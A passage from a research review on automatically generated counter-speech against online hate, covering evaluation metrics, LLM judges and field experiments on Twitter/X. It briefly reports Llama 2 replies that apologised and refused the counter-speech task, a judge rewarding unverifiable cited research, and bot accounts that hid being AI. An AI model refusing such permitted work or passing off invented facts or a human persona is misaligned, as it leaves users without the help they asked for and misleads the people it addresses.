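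*A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) gives the example of a CONAN post claiming that Muslims have nothing useful to add to "our culture". One operator's reply lists money, expertise and tasty food. Another operator replies that they would not have had an operation without a Muslim. Both replies answer the claim, but the only words they share are "the", "to" and "I", so either would score close to zero on word overlap if the other were the reference.

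A template has an advantage here, as Qian's fixed reply did, because many references contain its words. An invented generic reply to the post "Migrants steal our jobs" is "That is not true. All people deserve respect." An invented specific reply is "Migrants also open businesses, which create jobs for everyone." The table shows how many of each reply's words occur in three possible references, which is the simplest form of BLEU.

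| Reference | Generic reply | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| That is not true. Most people who move here take jobs that nobody else wants. | 5 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
| People said that about my grandparents, and it was not true then. | 4 of 8 | 0 of 9 |
| Is that so? Migrants also open businesses and hire people. | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The specific reply scores higher only when the reference makes the same argument, and then only by 44% to 38%. On average it scores lower, by 19% to 50%. BLEU can also use several references at once and count a word that occurs in any of them. With all three references, the gap shrinks to 56% against 63%, but few corpora have enough replies per post to do this. Multi-target CONAN averages 1.35.

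Measures of meaning such as BERTScore have a similar problem, since a different argument also has a different meaning. Lin and colleagues therefore added a classifier that checks only whether a text is counter-speech, so that a reply would not score lower for using a different strategy from the reference.

The human-written replies used as references may also be weak. Alali and colleagues used CSEval, a collection in which five experts scored replies from 1 to 5. For "coherence", which includes how specific the arguments are, 95% of the 1,397 human-written replies got a 1 or a 2. The experts may have been strict, but a model that reproduced these replies exactly would have got the same low scores from them.

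### Rating five aspects separately

In *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, Jones, Mo and colleagues did without references. They drew five aspects from NGO guidelines:

- **specificity**, how well focused arguments counter the post's key ideas;
- **opposition**, whether the reply contradicts the post, however weakly it argues;
- **relatedness**, how close the two texts are in subject or meaning;
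- **toxicity**, how rude the reply is;
- **fluency**, how well written it is.

ChatGPT turned each definition into a description of what one to five stars mean. Four judge models and crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then gave each reply a star rating and an explanation for each aspect, along with an overall score. The 180 replies came from a fine-tuned DialoGPT and from two models prompted without examples, ChatGPT and the open chat model Vicuna.

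The table shows how closely each measure followed the workers' average over the five aspects (Pearson correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation).

| Measure | All replies | DialoGPT's replies only |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to four words | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Prometheus 13B as judge | 0.78 | 0.41 |
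| GPT-4 as judge | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna 33B as judge | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The second column is the harder test, because a judge could do well in the first just by telling DialoGPT, the older model, from the two newer ones. The workers gave DialoGPT's replies 2.04 stars overall, ChatGPT's 4.36 and Vicuna's 4.02. Within DialoGPT's replies, only GPT-4's scores closely followed the workers'.

People liked DialoGPT's replies least, but its BLEU score was higher because it had trained on the corpus that supplied the references, which made its wording closer to theirs. Word overlap can therefore be somewhat useful for comparing replies from one fine-tuned model, but it is misleading when the comparison includes a chat model with its own style.

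Specificity got the lowest rating of the five aspects for all three generators, at 1.88 for DialoGPT, 4.18 for ChatGPT and 3.98 for Vicuna. The explanations for the ratings can also show what a reply missed. One post claimed that LGBT people want to brainwash children and that schools should not teach about gender identity. DialoGPT's reply defended people's right to be interested in their own identity. A worker and the Vicuna judge both gave it two stars for specificity and pointed out that it ignored the claim about brainwashing.

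### Turning comparisons into a ranking

Zubiaga and colleagues asked a judge to choose between two replies at a time. They compared nine sources of replies: human writers and four seven-billion-parameter models, each model in a prompted and a fine-tuned version.

1. Every system supplies a reply to each post.
2. Each reply meets every other reply to the same post, which makes 36 comparisons per post.
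3. JudgeLM, a version of Vicuna trained on GPT-4's judgments, reads the post and both replies and scores them. The higher score wins a point, and a tie gives each system half a point.
4. The total points determine the ranking.

The full test took 82,008 comparisons. Three people judged 720 of them, on 20 posts, to provide a human ranking. To compare two rankings of *n* systems, Spearman's correlation uses the difference *d* between a system's two positions:

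ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The paper reports a Spearman's ρ of 0.88 for JudgeLM and at most 0.50 for the older measures. But its results table places the human replies third in JudgeLM's ranking, even though three systems listed after them score higher than their 8.98. The mistake is probably in the rank, because the printed scores reproduce the paper's other correlation, a Pearson coefficient of 0.73. If the human replies are moved to sixth, as their score implies, the sum of squared rank differences rises from 14 to 36 and ρ falls to 0.70. JudgeLM still does better than the older measures, but by much less, and nine systems are few for such a comparison.

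### Rankings against scores

Some researchers ask a model for a particular kind of reply and use a classifier to check whether they got it. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, argue that a classifier used to compare models should be tested on whether it ranks them correctly. They fine-tuned classifiers on 2,728 pairs, had six language models write replies, and asked two experts to label 100 replies from each model for each attribute.

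Kendall's τ measured how closely each classifier's ranking of the six models agreed with the experts' ranking. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six models form 15 pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. The classifier for pointing out contradictions reached that value, although it had the lowest F1 score, 0.64. The classifier for empathy had an F1 of 0.81, but its ranking did not match the experts' significantly better than chance.

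A classifier's errors do little harm to a ranking of models if they affect every model equally. In a hypothetical case, 80% of model A's replies and 60% of model B's point out a contradiction. A classifier that misses 40% of the contradictions in both models' replies would find 48% and 36%, which ranks the models correctly. A classifier that misses 40% of A's but only 10% of B's is more accurate overall, but it would find 48% and 54%, which wrongly ranks B above A.

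This is a reason to check the ranking, but not to trust rankings in general. In the study by Cima and colleagues, the automatic ranking mostly contradicted the raters' order. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough. Zheng and colleagues tested classifiers for attributes such as empathy, so their results don't show whether an LLM judge can rank models by specificity.

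### Doubts about LLM judges

JudgeLM gave higher scores to long, detailed replies, while the human annotators preferred short, direct ones. It also rewarded replies that mentioned research, though it could not tell whether the research existed. This is a serious fault in a measure of specificity, because an invented statistic looks specific. JudgeLM even favoured some of Llama 2's replies that apologised and refused the task. Zubiaga and colleagues suspect it learned this from the judgments it was trained on, since OpenAI's models often respond this way.

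Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4 often gave Vicuna's replies lower scores than people did. They suggest that GPT-4 gives lower scores to text unlike its own, but they didn't test this directly, because GPT-4 wrote none of the replies. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* averages the scores of three judges to reduce such bias. Two of the three were also among the models being tested, so averaging can reduce the bias but may not remove it.

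All four judges in the Jones study sometimes confused one aspect with another. Asking about each aspect separately helped the weaker judges. Vicuna gave the reply about "a nation built on diversity" only one star overall, partly because it wrongly judged that the reply failed to challenge the post. It did not repeat that mistake when asked about opposition alone.

A judge comparing two replies may favour one because of the order in which they appear. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which is not about counter-speech, runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results.

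Using more models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Alali and colleagues compared the judgments of 12 open models with those of CSEval's experts on 1,400 human-written replies. When judging which of two replies to the same post was more coherent, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but OLMo's kappa with the experts was only 0.21. The models' agreement with the experts on whether a reply could be used without editing was close to zero.

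When the models scored replies one at a time, no model's kappa with the experts exceeded 0.19, although rank correlations reached 0.43. Rank correlation measures only whether a model puts replies in the same order as the experts, so a model that always gives one star too many can have a perfect rank correlation and a poor kappa. Four of the models gave almost every reply the lowest score regardless of the prompt. Comparing replies in pairs was not consistently better than scoring them individually, which weakens the case for ranking replies through tournaments of pairwise comparisons.

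These results are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues, though they look much worse. ChatGPT's replies are easier to tell from DialoGPT's than one human reply is from another, especially when the experts gave nearly all the human replies a 1 or a 2. Alali and colleagues derived the experts' preferences from these scores, and about half of the comparisons were ties. They tested none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be better judges.

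### When people disagree

Human ratings are the standard for all these tests, but raters often disagree. Jones's crowd workers agreed fairly well on opposition (0.68) and specificity (0.60), but only weakly on fluency (0.35).

Low agreement can mean that nearly all the replies are alike. The formula for kappa shows why:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 85% of replies and each calls half of the replies fluent, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If they still agree on 85% but each calls 90% of the replies fluent, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. Kappa for fluency can therefore fall as models become more fluent, even if the raters are just as careful.

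Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. In *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025), two annotators' agreement on the clarity of CONAN replies rose from 0.06 in the first round to 0.79 in the second. The rating scale also affects agreement. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity report kappas of 0.66 to 0.77 for their two experts, but only after reducing a scale with half points to "low", "medium" and "high".

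Some disagreement remains because people want different things from a reply. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), annotators preferred edited replies overall but often disagreed about individual ones. Averaging over many raters can still show which system people prefer, but not whether a particular reply is good.

### Showing that replies are specific

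A system can score high on specificity and still rank low overall. When two annotators rated Zubiaga's nine systems, the fine-tuned Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral, came first for specificity with 4.75 out of 5 but seventh overall with 2.30, partly because its replies were less coherent. Developers should therefore report specificity alongside coherence and a fact check, and score fluency separately. They should also report the average reply length and, for comparison, have the same raters score human replies and one fixed generic sentence.

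A stricter version of the shuffling test from the original CONAN study would be the most direct evidence of whether replies are specific to the posts they answer. Raters would see each reply under its own post or under another post about the same group, without knowing which, and say whether it answers the post's claim. If, for example, 90% of replies fit their own post and 70% also fit the other one, most of them are generic, even if they are well written. Both posts must be about the same group, because otherwise a reply could seem specific just by naming the right group.

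Studies that use an LLM judge should report how well it agrees with human raters on specificity alone, comparing only replies from the same system. Publishing the individual ratings would let others see whether raters disagreed about the replies or gave them all similar scores. Bonaldi and colleagues also recommend recruiting varied raters, including people like those who post or read hate, and building test suites that cover different types of hate. To test specificity, a suite could include many different claims about one group, so that no single reply would answer them all.

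## 2021 to 2026: tests on people who post hate, read replies or write them

Nearly all the ratings so far came from onlookers who guessed how someone else would react to a reply. A few teams have replied to real hateful posts on Twitter (now X) and recorded what the people who wrote or read the posts did next. Others have watched experts correct a model's drafts. Only one of these experiments compared AI-written replies adapted to each post with stock messages. The adapted replies did no better overall and did worse on some measures.

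### Stock messages on Twitter

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, set the benchmark with replies written by people. In the winter of 2020 to 2021 they found 1,350 English-speaking users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets, and randomly gave each user one of three kinds of reply or none:

- **Empathy**, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this".
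- **A warning**, such as "remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too".
- **Humour**, in the form of an animal picture with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

Users who received the empathy message were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete their tweet than users who received no message (0.2 standard deviations). Over the next four weeks, they also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average (0.1 standard deviations). Warnings and humour had no consistent effect.

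Even the empathy results are somewhat uncertain. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the reply had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. After a correction for testing six outcomes, the p-value was 0.053 for deletions and 0.112 for new xenophobic tweets. The same users also posted about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly, so the message may have made them tweet less without making them less hostile.

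Much of the same team ran a larger experiment a year later, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). It compared four kinds of reply to 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Three asked the tweet's author to see things from the attacked group's side. One told the author to imagine belonging to the group, another reported how a friend from the group felt, and the third began "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter". The fourth only expressed disapproval: "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this".

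Of the users who received no reply, 5.1% deleted their tweet. Deletion was not significantly more common after disapproval, at 6.6%, but it was after the three perspective messages combined, at 8.7% (p = 0.012 after correction). None of the replies significantly changed the share of xenophobic tweets in the following four weeks.

The disapproving message is a generic reply. The perspective messages are slightly more specific because they name the attacked group, but they don't address the claim either. The results don't show that naming the group helps, because none of the three perspective messages did significantly better than disapproval when Gennaro and colleagues compared them directly. The messages also differ in much more than whether they name the group.

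### AI-written replies against stock messages

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether a language model could improve on such messages. In June and July 2024 they searched X for hateful posts, checked them by hand and randomly assigned the people who had posted them to five groups. One group received no reply. Another received a stock message promoting empathy, and a third received a stock message warning of consequences, each chosen at random from a set of five. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters wrote empathic replies for the fourth group and warnings for the fifth. The prompt required each reply to be 30 to 40 words long and to "directly relate to the specific content" of the post.

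The analysis covers 2,664 users. For two weeks after the reply, the researchers tracked whether each user deleted the post, how many of up to 100 later posts a classifier labelled hateful, and how the average toxicity of the user's posts changed from the two weeks before.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Stock empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
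| AI-written empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Stock warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI-written warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences such as each user's earlier hateful posts. Compared with no reply, the stock warning led to 1.03 fewer hateful posts (p = 0.022). The AI-written empathetic reply made users 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the post (p = 0.035), and the stock empathetic reply had nearly the same effect (2.62 points, p = 0.055).

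The AI-written replies also did worse than the stock ones in two direct comparisons. Users wrote 0.84 more hateful posts after an AI-written warning than after a stock warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.80 percentage points more after an AI-written empathetic reply than after a stock one (p = 0.048). But neither kind of AI-written reply raised toxicity significantly compared with no reply.

"May backfire" is about the strongest conclusion these figures support. The study included 18 such comparisons, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and four did. With the correction that Hangartner and colleagues applied, even the lowest p-value would rise from 0.022 to 0.066. The results for AI-written empathy are also mixed. That group deleted the fewest posts and had the largest rise in toxicity, but it wrote fewer hateful posts than the group without a reply. If the groups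 were about equal in size, the difference in deletions is roughly 20 people versus 38.

There is better evidence that adapting the replies brought no large benefit. Each group had around 500 people, and the AI-written replies did not do significantly better than no reply or a stock message on any of the three outcomes.

After receiving empathetic messages written by AI, subscribers to X's paid service, whose posts the platform promotes, wrote significantly more hateful posts than non-subscribers did. But when the analysis took subscriptions into account, the difference between the AI-written and stock warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107).

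### Is a specific reply better?

The experiment on X casts doubt on an assumption in most research on generic replies, that more specific replies would work better. It isn't a clean test, partly because the AI-written replies were hardly specific. One post asked why Muslims hate Christians and complained that they never support Christians unless it benefits them. Llama's reply said that "it's unfair to generalize an entire community" and called for "building bridges, not stereotypes". It named the right group but didn't mention when Muslims and Christians have supported each other. Another post called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. Llama replied that such labels can harm the speaker's professional reputation, which doesn't answer the post either.

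The experiment also can't separate the effect of adapting a reply from the effect of having a model write it, because people wrote the stock messages and a model wrote the adapted ones. Separating them would take two more groups, one receiving adapted replies written by people and one receiving stock messages written by a model.

Bär and colleagues suspect that users recognised the machine's style. They cite research showing that people more readily identify tailored text as AI-generated, and that they react badly to empathy from a machine. This is plausible, since assistants easily picked out Llama 2's replies in Song's study. But nobody asked the users on X whether they thought a machine had written to them, and Song's replies were much longer.

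The content of the warnings may also explain the difference. The stock warnings appealed to the author's interests, with lines like "The internet has a long memory", and most did not say that the author had done anything wrong. Llama's warnings usually began with an accusation, for example that a term was "harmful and offensive", before mentioning the author's reputation. A public accusation could easily make someone defensive, and a reply adapted to a hateful post is more likely to contain one.

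The content of the messages could also explain why the two Twitter experiments nearly contradict each other. In 2021 empathy worked and warnings did not, while the 2024 experiment found the opposite. The 2021 empathy message was a single sentence about the people who were hurt. The "generic" empathy messages of 2024 were modelled on it but were less specific. They were short moral appeals that named no group and ended with lines such as "Together, we can build a kinder world".

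Bär and colleagues' preferred explanation for the contradiction is that X had become more hostile, so people had less to fear from posting hate. That could explain why empathy stopped working, but it fits less well with warnings starting to work.

Who appears to be replying also matters. *Behind the Counter* (2024), a study of why people write counter-speech, describes an earlier experiment in which replies from an account that appeared to belong to a high-status white man reduced the use of racist slurs. Bär's accounts gave only a unisex English name for their supposed owners.

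Ordinary conversations also give little support to the idea that a reply needs detailed facts. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. The least hate followed replies that stated a plain opinion without insults, even if the opinion wasn't factual. The study was observational, so people may have chosen plain opinions in discussions that were already calmer, although the researchers tried to compare similar cases. A plain opinion can also be specific, since "I don't think immigrants took your job" answers a claim without statistics.

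No field experiment has yet compared a reply that rebuts the post's claim with an equally polite one that doesn't. Until one does, rebutting the claim is easier to justify as a standard of honest argument than as a way to change the behaviour of people who post hate.

### People who read the replies

Counter-speakers mostly write for bystanders, and a reply that annoys the author may still influence those bystanders. In Gennaro's experiment, the xenophobic tweets received 1.98 further likes on average without a reply, 1.50 after disapproval and 0.91 after a perspective message. Deleted tweets counted as zero, but if the additional deletions involved tweets of average popularity, they would lower the average by only about 0.07. The difference between perspective messages and no reply was significant before correcting for multiple outcomes (p = 0.040) but not after (p = 0.080).

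Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, ran a similar test with AI-written replies. For about four weeks in 2023, their system searched Polish Twitter for hate against Ukrainian refugees and randomly assigned each tweet it found to receive a reply or not. GPT-4 wrote the replies using two fixed examples and the three most relevant of 23 checked articles, so they were closer to rebuttals than the replies in Bär's experiment. The researchers posted 753 replies and compared the tweets that received them with 729 that got no reply.

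They measured new likes per new view, which shows how readily the people who saw a tweet approved of it:

| Tweets included | Without reply | With reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, at least 10 new views | 0.0346 | 0.0266 | −23% |
| Original tweets, at least 100 new views | 0.0365 | 0.0337 | −8% |
| Tweets within a thread, at least 10 new views | 0.0331 | 0.0362 | +8% (reported) |
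| Tweets within a thread, at least 100 new views | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | −16% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that the replies "significantly decrease user engagement" is too broad. Podolak and colleagues suggest that readers are more likely to notice a reply directly under an original tweet, and that one reply gets lost among many under a popular tweet. Both explanations make sense, but they offered them after seeing the results.

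The AI-written replies also drew more discussion. Among original tweets with at least ten new views, other users replied about two and a half times as often per view as they did without the intervention. Podolak and colleagues did not analyse whether these users supported the refugees or attacked them. Just over half of GPT-4's replies included a link to a source. The links made no difference to likes, but replies with a link drew more responses. More discussion isn't necessarily good, since it may give a hateful tweet the attention that NGO guidelines warn about.

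In these experiments, the researchers did not ask the people under attack how a reply affected them. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers and practitioners, cites two studies in which counter-speech reduced the harm to the targets of hate. How specific a reply is might matter more to them than to the person who posted the hate. In Damo's test, volunteers from the attacked groups responded most strongly to the added evidence, but they had not just been attacked.

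### When people agree to talk

The strongest evidence that a model can change hostile beliefs comes from a different situation. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), published by an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. They first explained in their own words what they believed and what evidence they saw for it, and rated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

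- a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk the belief;
- a conversation with the same model about working from home;
- a short statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counterarguments.

The debunking conversation reduced belief substantially compared with the other two groups. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. The short statement closely resembles a generic denunciation, so the result is some of the best evidence that arguments work better than labels. But the conversation was also longer and gave people more attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specificity. The researchers do cite earlier work on other conspiracy theories in which the effect came mainly from the facts in the model's answers.

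A reply on social media lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. The participants had agreed to take part, and they had told the model what they believed and why, so it did not have to guess their claims. The model could also respond to their objections. Someone who receives an unrequested reply in public has an audience to impress and can ignore the reply. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) notes that in earlier studies, exchanges between political opponents, which are also often unwelcome, either had no effect or were polarising. People who endorse a conspiracy theory in a survey may also differ from those who post about it.

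A counter-speaker could try to start a conversation by asking a real question about the post, but a chat model's draft is less likely than a person's to include one.

### Experts who edit drafts

*Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) tests the arrangement many researchers recommend, in which a person decides what to do with a model's draft. The researchers wrote 108 hateful claims based on published fact-checks. GPT-4o-mini answered each claim in three ways: with fact-checkers' guidelines and an article, with NGO guidelines and reports, and with a mixture of both. Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO operators then corrected the drafts and marked the passages that supported them. As before, an editing effort above 0.4 means rewriting a draft would be about as quick as correcting it.

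| Guidelines and documents | Editor | Drafts changed | Editing effort, changed drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' | Fact-checker | 45% | 0.47 |
| NGOs' | NGO operator | 73% | 0.36 |
| Mixed | Fact-checker | 44% | 0.29 |
| Mixed | NGO operator | 68% | 0.35 |

The experts left 40% of the drafts unchanged. They still spent about eight minutes on each draft, as long as the CONAN operators took to write a reply from scratch and far longer than the operators in 2020 took to correct GPT-2's drafts. Much of that time probably went into checking facts and marking sources, which the earlier operators did not have to do. A draft full of facts may therefore save little time if someone has to verify them all.

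The edits also show what experts dislike. NGO operators most often removed the words "important" and "recognize", which the model often used in the phrase "it's important to recognize". In one case, a claim used Barack Obama's words to argue against letting people into the country without checks. The fact-checker made the draft reply shorter and more specific by deleting its last sentence, about balancing security with the contributions of immigrants, and adding that Obama had made the remark in 2005, as a senator.

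In a separate test, 37 people judged the corrected replies as bystanders, choosing from five options that ran from "no attempt made" to "very good". Higher averages are better:

| Guidelines and documents | Challenges the facts | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages agreement | Promotes empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGOs' | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
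| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The mixed replies ranked first or close to first on every measure, which suggests that a reply can correct a claim and still show concern for the people the claim attacks. They were also based on more material, so the guidelines may not be the only reason they did well. The raters judged whether a reply would discourage agreement with the claim, but nobody measured whether the raters themselves agreed with it less.

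The procedure needed a suitable document for every claim. Preparing the guidelines, documents and claims took about five months of one person's work. An operator may find that nobody has checked a new rumour yet.

### Bystanders, NGOs and what they want

Most people who see hate online don't respond. Obermaier and colleagues cite a survey in which only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech had intervened. Their report describes how AI could help at each stage of intervening, by pointing out hateful content, encouraging people to feel responsible, suggesting wording that suits the speaker's goal, and helping with angry responses afterwards.

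These are untested expert proposals, and the report gives reasons to doubt them. People who never intervene may not bother with a tool either, and reading suggestions takes effort even for willing people. Better wording also doesn't solve every problem. In one study, summarised in the Dangerous Speech Project's (2021) bibliography of research on the subject, people's willingness to step in depended on which group was under attack.

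*Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which people hesitated to post replies written entirely by AI, because doing so took away their personal voice and seemed inauthentic. A tool that lists possible arguments or asks what they want to say may therefore suit them better than one that writes a finished, polite paragraph, since it leaves more of the writing to them.

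Researchers have rarely consulted the people who post hate, read replies or write them. In a review of 74 studies, Dinkar and colleagues found 26 resources whose annotators or evaluators were the researchers themselves or other academics. Some papers call such people "experts", though others reserve the word for NGO staff. Access is an obstacle, and Jones and colleagues used crowd workers partly because they could not reach NGO operators directly.

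The reuse also makes progress harder to judge. Companies may have trained their models on CONAN and its successors. If so, a model could score well by reproducing human replies from its training data. Dinkar and colleagues acknowledge that this is speculation.

As an alternative, they worked for nearly two years with five British NGOs that deal with online violence against women and other gender-based abuse. The groups included a national charity for Black women, a local one for Muslim and minority ethnic women, and young survivors from a rural support centre. Participants discussed real hateful posts, including images, and how best to answer them. A corpus built with these five groups would probably contain posts and replies missing from existing corpora.

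### Telling people that a machine wrote the reply

In the two field experiments with AI-written replies, Podolak and colleagues stated that their account was a bot, while Bär and colleagues told users about the AI only after the experiment ended. Their accounts looked like ordinary people's and posted remarks about sunsets between replies. The experiments also differ in language, topic and outcome, so comparing them can't show the effect of disclosure.

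Bär's two explanations for a backlash imply different effects from labelling replies as machine-written. A label would make the reaction worse if people simply dislike machine-written empathy, but should help if they dislike being deceived. In the work on conspiracy theories that ADL's researchers cite, the debunking still worked when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments mattered more than their source, at least in a conversation people had agreed to. Researchers could test the effect of a label on social media by posting identical replies and randomly choosing which ones to label.

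Disclosure also limits what a reply can honestly contain. One of Gennaro's messages began with "My [Asian-American] friend", which a labelled bot cannot truthfully say. An operator who has such a friend can edit a draft and post it truthfully, but a system that posts by itself would have to lie or give up some of the replies that appear to work.

Labelled replies still need human review. Podolak's reviewers rejected 406 of GPT-4's 1,282 replies. In 238 of these cases the original tweet wasn't hateful, so the bot would have wrongly accused someone in public. The other 168, about 13% of all the replies, had faults such as irrelevance or invented facts. Cima and colleagues say that users and communities should be able to contest an automated reply, which they can only do if they know it was automated.
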